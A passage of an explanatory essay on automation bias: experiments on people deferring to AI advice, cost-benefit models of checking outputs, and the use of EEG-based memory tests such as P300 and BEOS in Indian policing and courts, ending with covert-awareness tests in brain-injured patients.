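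Time pressure may make the errors worse without making them more common. Rosbach and colleagues, in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts changed their judgement to match contradictory advice 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 cases and abandoned a right judgement in 38. The researchers report an automation-bias rate of 7% with or without time pressure, but experts who followed wrong advice under time pressure ended up further from the true value. With only 38 such cases, the comparison is rough. (The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the 54% of right answers that participants abandoned in the eardrum study.)

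### The output as a short cut

Mosier and Skitka argue that people use the output instead of looking for evidence because thinking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias.

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, suggest that the short cut is a form of base-rate neglect, in which people judge a case by the evidence in front of them and ignore how common the outcome is. Suppose a program flags 90% of fraudulent benefit claims and 10% of honest ones, and 2% of all claims are fraudulent. The probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent is:

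(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 15.5%

An official who takes the program's 90% detection rate as the probability of fraud overestimates that probability almost sixfold. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that this kind of error explains over-reliance, but they have not tested whether it does in practice. In their remedy, the user states a base rate and the computer combines it with the AI's suggestion. This could count the prior twice if the suggestion came from a brain decoder with a language model.

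Taking a short cut isn't always a mistake, since participants in the eardrum study would have scored higher if they had copied every suggestion. The short-cut explanation also fits poorly with cases where people look at the evidence, reach the right answer and then abandon it, as the pathologists did 38 times.

### Trust

Those cases are easier to explain if people trust the system more than its performance justifies. People can have this trust before they use the system. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, participants trusted it more, despite having been told that it made twice as many errors as they did.

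It is less clear how much trust comes from earlier correct outputs. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. The first three were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

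General attitudes to AI had a larger effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI noticed more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* summarises a similar result from 295 people who judged whether photographs of faces were real or computer-generated. Those with a more positive view of AI were worse at telling them apart when they received guidance labelled as coming from AI, but not when the guidance was presented as human advice.

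Both experiments favoured sceptics, however, because the guidance on faces was right only half the time and four of the last seven suggestions in Beck's experiment were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57%, and accepting them all 43%. With a more accurate aid, the same scepticism could lower a person's score. Excessive trust is also not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that both West Point cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

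### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use the short-cut and trust explanations to distinguish two forms of automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person acts on an output, or on the absence of one, without checking available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person does so even after paying attention to that evidence. A student in Skitka's simulator who never looked at the gauge showed the weak form, and a student who preferred the less reliable aid in Skitka's written scenarios showed the strong form.

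Jovchevski and colleagues give the pathologists as an example of strong automation bias. They consider the objection that a pathologist who is unsure of an estimate might reasonably defer to a system with a good record, and that the experiment did not control for confidence. They reply that trust is appropriate only if it matches what the system can do, however confident the user feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI's training data contain too few people with such incomes, but accepts its high-risk rating because the AI has usually been right. They argue that if the rating is wrong, the officer's decision was biased.

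The loan officer is a convincing example because he knows a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case. The pathologists are a less convincing example. They improved their answer in 29 of their 67 switches, and they may have reasoned the same way in the other 38. Classing only the harmful switches as bias means judging the decisions by their outcomes.

A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, provides better evidence. Participants saw a stranger's record in a game, judged whether the stranger would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. If low confidence alone explained the change, participants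 should have followed the expert as well.

Both weak and strong automation bias require accessible evidence, which Jovchevski and colleagues define as information that someone with the expertise of the role, making the best use of it, could recognise as contradictory. Evidence doesn't count if the system's design or an unreasonable workload puts it out of practical reach. By this definition, a relative who accepts a decoded sentence with nothing to compare it against shows neither form. Any fault is more likely to lie with whoever gave the relative an output they could not check.

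### What is wrong with deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak automation bias in a high-stakes decision can amount to negligence, because the person should have looked at the evidence. They argue that strong automation bias is wrong for other reasons. In their example, a radiologist sees two warning signs, a lung nodule's irregular edges and the patient's heavy smoking, but discharges the patient because the system classified the nodule as benign.

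They argue that this compromises the radiologist's autonomy, because someone who is confident that the nodule is dangerous but acts as if it were harmless is acting against their own belief. This argument doesn't cover a radiologist who is unsure, so they add that autonomy also requires being able to revise one's beliefs. One error need not reduce a person's trust in a generally reliable system, but if that trust stays the same through repeated errors, there is reason to doubt that the person is exercising this ability. Employers can also undermine autonomy by demanding a long justification for every override, which gradually discourages staff from seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

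Jovchevski and colleagues also base an argument on the duty owed to the patient. Institutions keep a person in the process so that someone weighs the reasons that apply to each case. A radiologist who says "I saw the irregular edges, but the system is usually right" has given a reason to trust the system without addressing the evidence about this patient. The researchers consider an error made this way more troubling than the same error made by a system openly given the authority to decide.

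A patient may reply that the correct diagnosis matters more than who reasoned about it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify. So the reach of their argument depends partly on whether the person or the system is usually right when they disagree. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the aid was right more often than the person when they disagreed.

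### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice that responds to costs and benefits. A simple model captures the idea. Checking an output pays when:

P(error) × loss × P(check catches the error) > cost of checking

The loss is the harm from acting on a wrong output, measured in the same units as the effort of checking. The table shows four situations as seen by the person deciding whether to check.

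| Situation | Error rate | Loss to this person | Catch rate | Benefit of checking | Cost | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 100 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| More accurate aid | 2% | 100 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 | No |
| Others bear most of the loss | 5% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | No |
| No way to check | 5% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |

If an uncaught error causes a loss of 100, checking catches 80% of errors, and the effort of checking a case is equivalent to a loss of 2, then checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 2.5%. A more accurate aid can therefore lead to more uncaught errors. At a 5% error rate, the person checks and misses one error in five, so 1% of cases end in an uncaught error. At a 2% error rate, the person stops checking, so 2% of cases do. The person is still better off, because the average total loss per case falls from 3 (2 for checking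 and 1 for missed errors) to 2.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Even without a cognitive bias, a small difference in workers' ability to catch errors can lead one to check carefully and another to skip checking entirely. A better AI can also make a worker's output less valuable to the employer if the worker is poor at catching errors and responds by delegating more.

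Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 cases from a chest X-ray dataset. A reading counted as right only if it matched expert labels for all 14 possible conditions. Working alone, the clinician was right in 17 cases and the AI in 14. With the AI's help, the clinician was right in 15 and took about a third less time. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The differences in accuracy amount to a few cases, and the researchers present the exercise as a way to estimate the model's quantities, not as a test of the model.

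To test whether the reward for a right answer affects over-reliance, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 114 participants to find the exits of difficult mazes with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when each maze they solved correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In other experiments, over-reliance also fell when the AI's explanation made its errors easier to see.

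Beck and colleagues found that a bonus had no consistent effect, but they offered only £0.75, and only to the most accurate 10% of participants, so an average participant could expect to gain 7.5 pence for the whole task. The researchers also suggest that participants were already doing their best and that the task was too difficult for extra effort to help.

People with a professional reason to check may also rely less on wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five studies finding automation bias recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four others with suitable experts found none. Experts differ from online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so this comparison can't show whether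 any difference comes from being better at catching errors or having more to lose from them. Expertise doesn't fully protect against automation bias, as the experienced doctors in the eardrum study showed.

A limitation of the model is that people must estimate the error rate to know whether checking is worthwhile. Skitka's students underestimated how many events their aid announced, and people who use an aid that rarely errs have few chances to learn when it fails.

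### The cost of disagreeing

Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of making it more work to disagree with an AI. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Some participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others could move on.

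Participants who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence of automation bias. But these participants were no less accurate overall, scoring 68% compared with 66% for the others, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The small difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent.

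The experiment shows that people disagree less when disagreeing takes more work. A similar effect seems likely when an organisation requires staff to justify every departure from a system's recommendation, though the experiment did not test that. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

The participants' success also depended on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. All of the participants had the table, but many lacked the knowledge to check it.

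### When someone else bears the loss

Suppose a wrong output causes a loss of 100, but only 10 of that falls on the official who accepted it, perhaps through a reprimand. Over 1,000 cases with a 5% error rate, the official would lose 2,000 by checking and would catch 40 errors. This would prevent total losses of 4,000, but only 400 of that would have fallen on the official. The official is therefore better off skipping the checks, even though this leaves everyone else 3,600 worse off.

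Accepting an output can also protect the person who decides. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider tools that predict reoffending particularly reliable. These respondents still preferred to use the tools because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count this as automation bias, since it results from institutional incentives. Warning these judges that the tools make mistakes would probably change little, because many already know it.

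People should check more when they are answerable for errors, because they have more to lose from a mistake. Skitka's later work supports this. Participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for the tracking task.

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not be enough to make them check outputs more closely. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on hiring, 32 participants received an instruction stressing their responsibility for the decision. In one task, they clicked on a level with more detailed information an average of 14.5 times, compared with 12.5 times for the 28 people in the control group. Individuals varied so much that a difference of two clicks could easily be due to chance.

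Whether people check AI outputs may also depend on whether they see their colleagues checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which checking collapsed when workers could see others using AI without verifying it, and became nearly universal when they could clearly see others checking. The simulation used no human data, so it describes a possible mechanism but doesn't show that real workplaces behave this way.

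### When the user cannot check

If the catch rate is zero, checking never pays, however serious the loss. The user instead has to decide whether to act on the output at all. Acting makes sense when the expected gain from a right output exceeds the expected loss from a wrong one:

(1 − P(error)) × gain > P(error) × loss

If acting on a correct output does 10 units of good and acting on a wrong one does 100 units of harm, the user should act only if the error rate is below about 9%. When a sentence is decoded from someone's brain activity, the user rarely knows the error rate for that person at that moment. Published error rates come mostly from tests in which researchers knew the intended words.

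Asking the patient to repeat the answer is a natural check, but repeated outputs may share the same error. In the earlier example, the brain signal favoured "I want to stop" by 3 to 1, while the prior favoured "I want to sleep" by 9 to 1. A system that decodes each attempt separately would print "sleep" whenever the signal had that strength. If a system instead combined independent signals from three attempts, they would favour "stop" by 27 to 1, enough to outweigh the prior. A nurse who sees the same sentence three times can't tell whether the system decoded the attempts separately or combined them.

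Over-reliance is also difficult to measure when outputs cannot be checked, because researchers usually measure it by counting the wrong outputs that people accept. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest judging the reasoning instead, by asking whether the person considered other relevant information and gave it appropriate weight.

### Fluent presentation and "seductive allure"

People who can't check an output may judge it by how well it reads. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* summarises research in which people preferred explanations that were longer, gave more causes, or included a label that explained nothing. This is only indirect evidence about AI and decoded speech, because preferring an explanation is different from acting on it. A confident presentation may affect reliance less than one would expect. In studies cited by Mikhaylova and colleagues, people felt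 less confident when a system presented a prediction as less certain, but they relied on it just as much.

Some researchers have claimed that neuroscience is especially persuasive. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave participants good explanations of psychological findings, which gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones, which merely restated it (*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*). Some versions of each also contained neuroscience that added nothing to the argument. Non-experts found explanations with the irrelevant neuroscience more satisfying, especially when the explanation was bad. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, a review, further experiments by Weisberg's group found that any reference to the brain could have this effect, even without technical language.

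McCabe and Castel, also in 2008, reported that brain images made people judge scientific arguments more favourably. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews, one by Farah and Hook, and several other studies that failed to replicate this result. The effect of verbal neuroscience explanations has held up better, but it may not be specific to neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that it might arise mainly because people like explanations that refer to smaller or more fundamental parts.

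The corresponding claim about AI is that people defer to a machine because it seems intelligent. In a 2016 study of robots in emergency evacuations, Robinette and colleagues found that people followed a robot even though they had just seen it perform poorly. An emergency leaves little time to look for another way out, so the difficulty of checking the robot's directions could also explain this result. Later research suggests that trust in such machines varies with the situation.

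Giattino, Kwong and colleagues (2019), in *The Seductive Allure of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Neurotechnology*, suggested that the two effects could combine in devices that use AI to interpret EEG, making them "doubly-alluring". They acknowledged that the evidence for each effect was mixed and said they knew of no studies of the combination. They also cited a mock-juror experiment in which EEG evidence influenced judgements, but less than the overall strength of the case did.

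Weisberg and colleagues collected ratings of how satisfying an explanation seems. Those ratings can't establish whether a doctor or juror would act on a decoder's output. To test that directly, researchers could give people the same wrong statement about a patient, vary whether it appears to come from a brain recording, an AI, both or neither, and count how many people in each group act on it.

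## Brain-based evidence in police work and courts

Police and courts have used two EEG tests to look for a suspect's memory of a crime. One checks for a brain response to details that only someone involved should recognise. The other, from India, is supposed to detect whether the suspect lived through the event. In both tests, investigators supply all the words and pictures and an examiner classifies the brain's responses to them, so neither test recovers the content of a memory. The result goes to a detective or judge who usually cannot check it.

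### The P300 test

The concealed information test began as a polygraph technique for finding out whether a suspect knew details of a crime. Palmer's *Time to Take Brain-Fingerprinting Seriously?* credits Farwell and Donchin with an influential EEG version in 1991. This version uses the P300, a response that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something that the brain registers as significant or surprising. P300 spellers use the same response to find the letter a user wants.

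Palmer explains the method with a staged theft. One of 50 people at a seminar takes a phone from a closed drawer that also contains a black stapler, a blue plastic mug and some keys. The examiner then shows each person a random sequence of three kinds of item:

- Probes are details that only the thief should know, such as the stapler and the mug.
- Targets are details that everyone knows, such as the murals on the walls.
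- Irrelevant items have nothing to do with the seminar or the theft.

A sequence has 30 to 50 items. The examiner repeats it many times and averages the responses, so a test can take three hours. If a person's response to the probes resembles their response to the targets, the examiner reports "information present". If it resembles their response to the irrelevant items, the examiner reports "information absent". The third possible result is "indeterminate".

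The choice of irrelevant items matters a great deal. An innocent person who knows that the phone was in a desk drawer may find "stapler" more meaningful than a nonsense word, and could respond to it for that reason. Other things that people keep in drawers, such as scissors or a ruler, would therefore make a fairer comparison than nonsense items, which Palmer suggests could be used.

Farwell and Donchin also calculated a statistical confidence for each person's result. This figure measures how clearly the response to the probes resembles one of the other two responses. A detective could easily mistake it for the probability that the person committed the crime.

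Farwell later added a slower part of the brain's response to the analysis and sold the idea to investigators as "brain fingerprinting". He reports 99.9% accuracy and says he has never had a false positive or a false negative. In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*, a 2010 judgment of India's Supreme Court, Chief Justice Balakrishnan noted that the technique had not undergone rigorous independent study. He also quoted an Oklahoma court that rejected Farwell's evidence in 2005 because only Farwell's own affidavit supported his claims.

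A guilty person may be able to defeat the test. Palmer cites a 2013 study by Bergström and colleagues, who found that people could conceal guilty knowledge by deliberately suppressing the memory. Forgetting could have the same effect. Farwell tested Terry Harrington many years after an Iowa court convicted him of murder in 1978, and reported that Harrington had no memory of details of the killing. That could be because he was never there, or because he had forgotten those details or never noticed them. Iowa's Supreme Court granted Harrington relief in 2003 because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect, and it gave the brain test no weight.

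### From recognising a detail to committing the crime

Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90% of guilty people (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 90% of innocent people (its specificity). If one in ten of the people tested is guilty, a positive result is right only half the time. The table shows how this changes with the proportion of guilty people among 1,000 tested.

| Guilty among those tested | Guilty people with a positive result | Innocent people with a positive result | Chance that a positive result is right |
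|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The last row matches Palmer's seminar, with one thief among 50 people. If the examiner tested all 50, about five innocent people would test positive.

A negative result is more informative. If one in ten people tested is guilty, only 1.2% of those with a negative result are guilty. But if suspects suppressed their memories enough to cut the test's sensitivity to 50%, the figure would rise to 5.8%.

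These calculations assume that only guilty people know the probes. Balakrishnan points out that a suspect might have learned them from newspapers, television or conversation, or from an investigator who let them slip. A bystander who saw a robbery would recognise its details as well as the robber would. (Palmer calls the test a knowledge detector for this reason, and gives the example of someone whom others force to take part.)

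Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people are guilty and 200 of the innocent people also know the probes. A test that detected recognition perfectly would give 300 positive results, only a third of them from guilty people. With 90% sensitivity and specificity for recognition, it would give 340 positive results, including 90 from guilty people, so about 26% of the people who tested positive would be guilty. Better EEG analysis can't fix this, because these innocent people really do recognise the details.

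Repeating the test doesn't fix it either. If errors were independent, two positive results would raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 90%. But an innocent person who read about the murder weapon in a newspaper will recognise it both times.

### BEOS and "experiential knowledge"

The Indian test, Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), is supposed to solve this problem by separating what a person has experienced from what they have only heard about. According to Cummings, in *Indian Courts Criticized for Using Brain Scans*, the Indian neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan developed it.

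In a test described on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the suspect sits silently with eyes shut during an EEG recording while an investigator reads statements aloud. Some are parts of the prosecution's account, such as "I bought arsenic", and others are neutral, such as "The sky is blue". Software then analyses the response to each statement for signs that the person is recalling an experience rather than just understanding the words. An examiner who finds such signs infers that the person has "experiential knowledge" of the event.

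Unlike the other example statement, "I bought arsenic" is an accusation of murder, and a suspect has probably heard it from the police. It could provoke fear or anger, or bring back a vivid memory of an interrogation. To separate those reactions from a memory of buying arsenic, an examiner would at least need equally incriminating false statements, such as "I bought cyanide". Even then, an innocent suspect who had heard only the arsenic accusation from the police might respond to it more strongly.

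BEOS also depends on the backward inference described earlier. Testing that inference would require comparing people who had done something with people who had only heard, repeatedly and in detail, that they had done it. The legal scholar Henry Greely told ReachMD that no peer-reviewed publication had described BEOS and that he had only a pamphlet from its creator. Without a published method, a defence lawyer cannot find out how often the test gives a positive result for innocent people who know the accusation well.

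BEOS can make the prosecution's story look as if it came from the suspect's brain. The language model in the speech decoders described earlier can supply much of a sentence, but in BEOS the investigators write every sentence. The recording can be used, at most, to judge how the suspect responded to each one.

### The conviction of Aditi Sharma

Aditi Sharma was engaged to Udit Bharati but left him for Pravin Khandelwal, whom she later married. Bharati died of arsenic poisoning, and prosecutors accused Sharma of giving him poisoned prasad, a food offering. Wooster summarises the case in *State of Maharashtra v. Sharma* and notes that Sharma agreed to take the BEOS test, for which an examiner connected 32 electrodes to her head.

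On 12 June 2008 a court in Pune convicted Sharma and Khandelwal and sentenced both to life in prison. According to a press report quoted in *India Using Brain Scans to Prove Guilt in Court* (Schneier, 2008), the judge cited the scan as proof that Sharma had "experiential knowledge" that only the killer could have. Murphy (2008) published the full ruling on a Stanford law blog in *BEOS ruling from Indian court*. According to Greely, the prosecution also had a polygraph result for Sharma, but it had no brain scan or polygraph result for her husband.

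The Bombay High Court later released both on bail. Murphy, in *Update on Indian BEOS case*, reports that the High Court found no real evidence that Khandelwal had joined a conspiracy. It also found no compelling evidence that Sharma had possessed the poisoned prasad, which it said someone might have planted. Neither bail order mentions the BEOS test, so the High Court neither endorsed nor rejected it. Bail did not overturn the couple's convictions.

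Suppose the judge had considered Sharma 50% likely to be guilty before learning the test result. With the 90% sensitivity and specificity of the earlier example, a positive result would justify raising that to 90%. If the evidence about the prasad then turned out to be worthless, and the starting probability should have been 10%, the same result would justify only 50%. A judge who treats the scan as separate confirmation may not notice that its value depends so heavily on the rest of the case. (BEOS may also be much less accurate than this imaginary test.)

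People often take the case as a warning about deferring to brain evidence. Murphy says that the ruling relied heavily on BEOS and contains many serious flaws. The case is weaker evidence of automation bias, because we cannot know what the judge would have decided without the scan, and Sharma's guilt is disputed. The judge may also have deferred to the forensic expert who presented the result as much as to the machine. The judge's clearest error was treating a test of unknown accuracy as proof.

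### The Selvi judgment

India's Supreme Court decided the Selvi case on 5 May 2010. Balakrishnan wrote the judgment for a panel of three judges. The judgment covers polygraphs, interviews under the drug sodium pentothal, and a brain test called the Brain Electrical Activation Profile, which it describes as a P300 test. Forensic laboratories had been running these tests on the orders of lower courts, even when the suspect did not consent.

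The judgment did not overturn Sharma's conviction. The appeals it decided had all reached the Supreme Court between 2004 and 2007, before her trial ended. They concerned whether the authorities could force people to take the tests.

Accounts of the result differ. A briefing from the Carnegie Council describes the court as having barred the use of brain scans in court without the suspect's consent. The judgment goes further:

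- No one may be forced to take any of the tests, whether in a criminal investigation or otherwise.
- A person may volunteer, with safeguards that include access to a lawyer and recording the consent before a magistrate.
- Even when a person volunteers, the results by themselves are not admissible as evidence.
- Information or objects that police later discover with the help of a voluntary test can be admissible.

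Even with Sharma's consent, her scan would therefore not have been admissible by itself under these rules. Balakrishnan reasoned that a person has no conscious control over their responses during the test. This reasoning applies to BEOS as well as the P300 test, but the finding that people can suppress their memories complicates it. If some suspects can hide what they know, they partly control their responses, which also makes the result less reliable.

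One lower court had reasoned that a brain test does not compel testimony because the suspect gives no verbal answer. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that the results convey a person's knowledge of relevant facts, so forcing someone to provide them violates the right against self-incrimination.

Balakrishnan also considered how brain test results might affect a judge. India has no juries, and the same judge decides whether to admit evidence and whether the defendant is guilty. A judge who excludes a brain test after examining it still knows the result. Balakrishnan cited a Canadian court's concern that scientific techniques can cloud judgement through an "aura of infallibility". He offered no experimental evidence that this happens to judges, but his argument holds even if the effect is small, since a test of doubtful reliability should have little influence on a verdict.

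The rule about later discoveries gives police a reason to keep using the tests. If a volunteer's responses lead officers to stolen jewellery, the jewellery can be evidence even though the brain recording can't. Finding the jewellery also provides an independent check on the test, but this check works only when there is something to find. If a positive result only leads police to question the same suspect more aggressively, the result remains unconfirmed.

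### How mock jurors weigh EEG evidence

*The Limited Effect of Electroencephalography Memory Recognition Evidence* (Shen, 2017) directly tested how people use brain evidence when judging a defendant, whereas the studies discussed earlier tested reliance on AI advice. The 868 online and 611 in-person participants read two short fictional cases. According to *Is memory-decoding technology coming to the courtroom?* (Oxford University Press), one defendant denied seeing a memo used for insider trading, and the other denied seeing a stolen blue diamond.

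Participants received either no expert evidence or an EEG or polygraph result that incriminated or exculpated the defendant. The rest of the case was weak (the defendant had an alibi), of medium strength, or strong (the defendant had a motive). The combinations were most informative when the EEG result conflicted with the other facts, such as when it incriminated a defendant with an alibi.

The EEG evidence affected participants' judgements in some situations, but the strength of the case mattered more. Shen concludes that people take such evidence into account without being "seduced" by it. This counts against the strongest version of the seductive-allure claim, that brain evidence outweighs all other evidence.

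It doesn't establish that participants gave the evidence the right weight. Suppose a juror considers a defendant 30% likely to be guilty, then raises this to 45% after learning of an incriminating EEG result. If the test has 90% sensitivity and specificity for guilt, the juror should have gone up to 79%, so stopping at 45% is under-reliance. If the test is worthless, the juror should have stayed at 30%, so any increase is over-reliance. The cases were also fictional, so there was no true verdict to score answers against.

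The comparison with case strength also depends on what the researchers put in each version. An alibi or a motive can change a case a great deal, so an EEG result could have less influence than the difference between versions and still have too much. *The Difficulty of Discerning the Effect of Neuroscience* (Meixner, 2018) examines what researchers can learn from these data. One difficulty is that a short written case is very different from a trial, where an expert may spend hours explaining brain recordings and a defence lawyer may challenge each step. Those differences could make the evidence more or less persuasive.

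The participants weren't judges either. Judges have more practice in weighing evidence, which might make them more sceptical, but they also hear from experts regularly and may come to trust them. The judge who ruled against Sharma gave a brain test great weight, but one case can't show how often that happens.

### Police use since Selvi

Police in India have continued to use BEOS. In December 2022, South First's *Karnataka Police is encouraging Brain Fingerprinting tech for crime detection* reported that a senior officer had sent a circular to every police station in Karnataka. It asked investigators to use new technology, including a BEOS device that the force had recently acquired. Dahal and Shrestha report that investigators in Nepal used P300 tests and BEOS in a murder case in 2024. They warn of false positives and threats to privacy.

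News reports of successes are weak evidence that the tests work. South First's *Karnataka cops finally solve 18-month-old gold theft case* (2023) credits brain mapping with solving a theft, but the police also used a polygraph. A test can help solve a case without detecting a memory. Balakrishnan warned that suspects might incriminate themselves because they believe a test will extract the truth, or because the police confront them with its results. A fake machine could produce confessions in the same way, and some of them could be false. Judging the test's accuracy would also require knowing how often it pointed to people who turned out to be innocent.

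No one in Shen's experiment played a detective. Detectives help choose the probes and often already have a theory of the crime, so they may be quick to accept a result that agrees with it. They can also search a home, make an arrest or drop another suspect because of a result that no court would admit. If the result is wrong, dropping the other suspect can let the guilty person escape as well as put an innocent person at risk.

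In the Karnataka theft, police turned to the tests because the investigation had made no progress in a year and a half. Shen's participants had an alibi or a motive to weigh against the EEG result. Detectives in a stalled investigation may have little other evidence, so the result could influence them much more than it influenced the participants.

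## Brain readings in clinical and workplace decisions

Doctors, relatives and employers may have to make decisions based on a brain reading and little other evidence. The table lists four uses of such readings outside the courts.

| Use | Output | Decision | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness tests | "Response" or "no response" to a command | Life support, rehabilitation | Repeated bedside examinations |
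| Anaesthesia monitors | A number from 0 to 100 | Dose of anaesthetic | Anaesthetic in the patient's breath |
| Communication BCIs | "Yes", "no" or a sentence | Treatment and consent | Questions with known answers |
| Attention and fatigue headsets | A score or an alert | Rest breaks, discipline, hiring | Driving or work performance |

The studies described below mostly measure how often the devices err, not whether people follow a device when it is wrong.

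### Tests for awareness

*Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a narrative review, describes an influential early case. A young woman had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury, meaning she was sometimes awake but showed no sign of awareness. In 2006 Owen and colleagues put her in an fMRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. Her brain responded to each task much as healthy volunteers' brains did.

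In cognitive motor dissociation, a patient doesn't respond to commands at the bedside, but a brain recording indicates that they are carrying out a mental task. In a typical test, an examiner repeatedly asks the patient to imagine a movement and then to rest. Software reports a response if the recordings from the two conditions differ by more than a set threshold.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI, EEG or both. The rate varied from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and analyses and recruited different patients.

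The share of unresponsive patients who showed a response also depended on the number of tests. It was 18% among those who had only fMRI, 13% among those who had only EEG, and 46% among those who had both. A second test may catch patients whom the first misses, but it also adds another chance of a false positive. The two tests agreed little more often than expected by chance, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.04 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

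False negatives are common. Of another 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, 69 (62%) showed no response on the brain tests. The tests require several minutes of sustained attention, which may be harder than squeezing a hand once. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient who failed an fMRI test, later recovered, and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) argue in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* that the lack of a response should be treated as inconclusive rather than negative.

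False positives are harder to find, because an unresponsive patient cannot say whether they were doing the task. In the preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings made without any command, so every reported response was false. Among 974 hospital patients, seven of the analyses reported a response in at most 6.9% of those tested. The other three did so in 13.8%, 22.2% and 23.3%, and the rates were similar in 730 new patients. The same three analyses reported responses in 12% to 27% of patients who were in a coma a day after cardiac arrest.

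Repeating a test made false responses more likely. In one analysis, the share of patients with at least one false response rose from about 14% after one run to 63% after seven. Doctors have good reason to repeat these tests because patients' alertness fluctuates, but the threshold for counting a response has to become stricter with more runs.

The analysis with the highest rate of false responses treated several estimates from the same command as independent evidence. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the analysis reported false responses in 0.8% of new patients and still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting. Bodien and colleagues cite the original version among their centres' methods, so some of their 60 positive results could be false.

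Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt the analyses from published descriptions and code, so these are not the error rates of the tests as hospitals use them. Their results also don't establish that any patient in the original studies was misclassified, and one of the three analyses is used only to decide who should begin training with a BCI. The rebuilding was also uncertain. A second version of the BCI analysis, written from the same publication, reported responses in 96.0% of recordings, compared with 26.5% for the first, so two hospitals following one paper could end up with very different tests.

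Suppose that before any test, a doctor thinks an unresponsive patient has a 30% chance of being able to follow commands. The table assumes the test detects 38% of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, the rate Bodien and colleagues found among people who followed commands at the bedside.

| False-positive rate | Probability after a response | Probability after no response |
|---|---|---|
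| 5% | 77% | 22% |
| 23% | 41% | 26% |

A missing response barely changes the doctor's estimate, but how much a response changes it depends on the false-positive rate, which the doctor may not know.

### From a test result to a decision about life support

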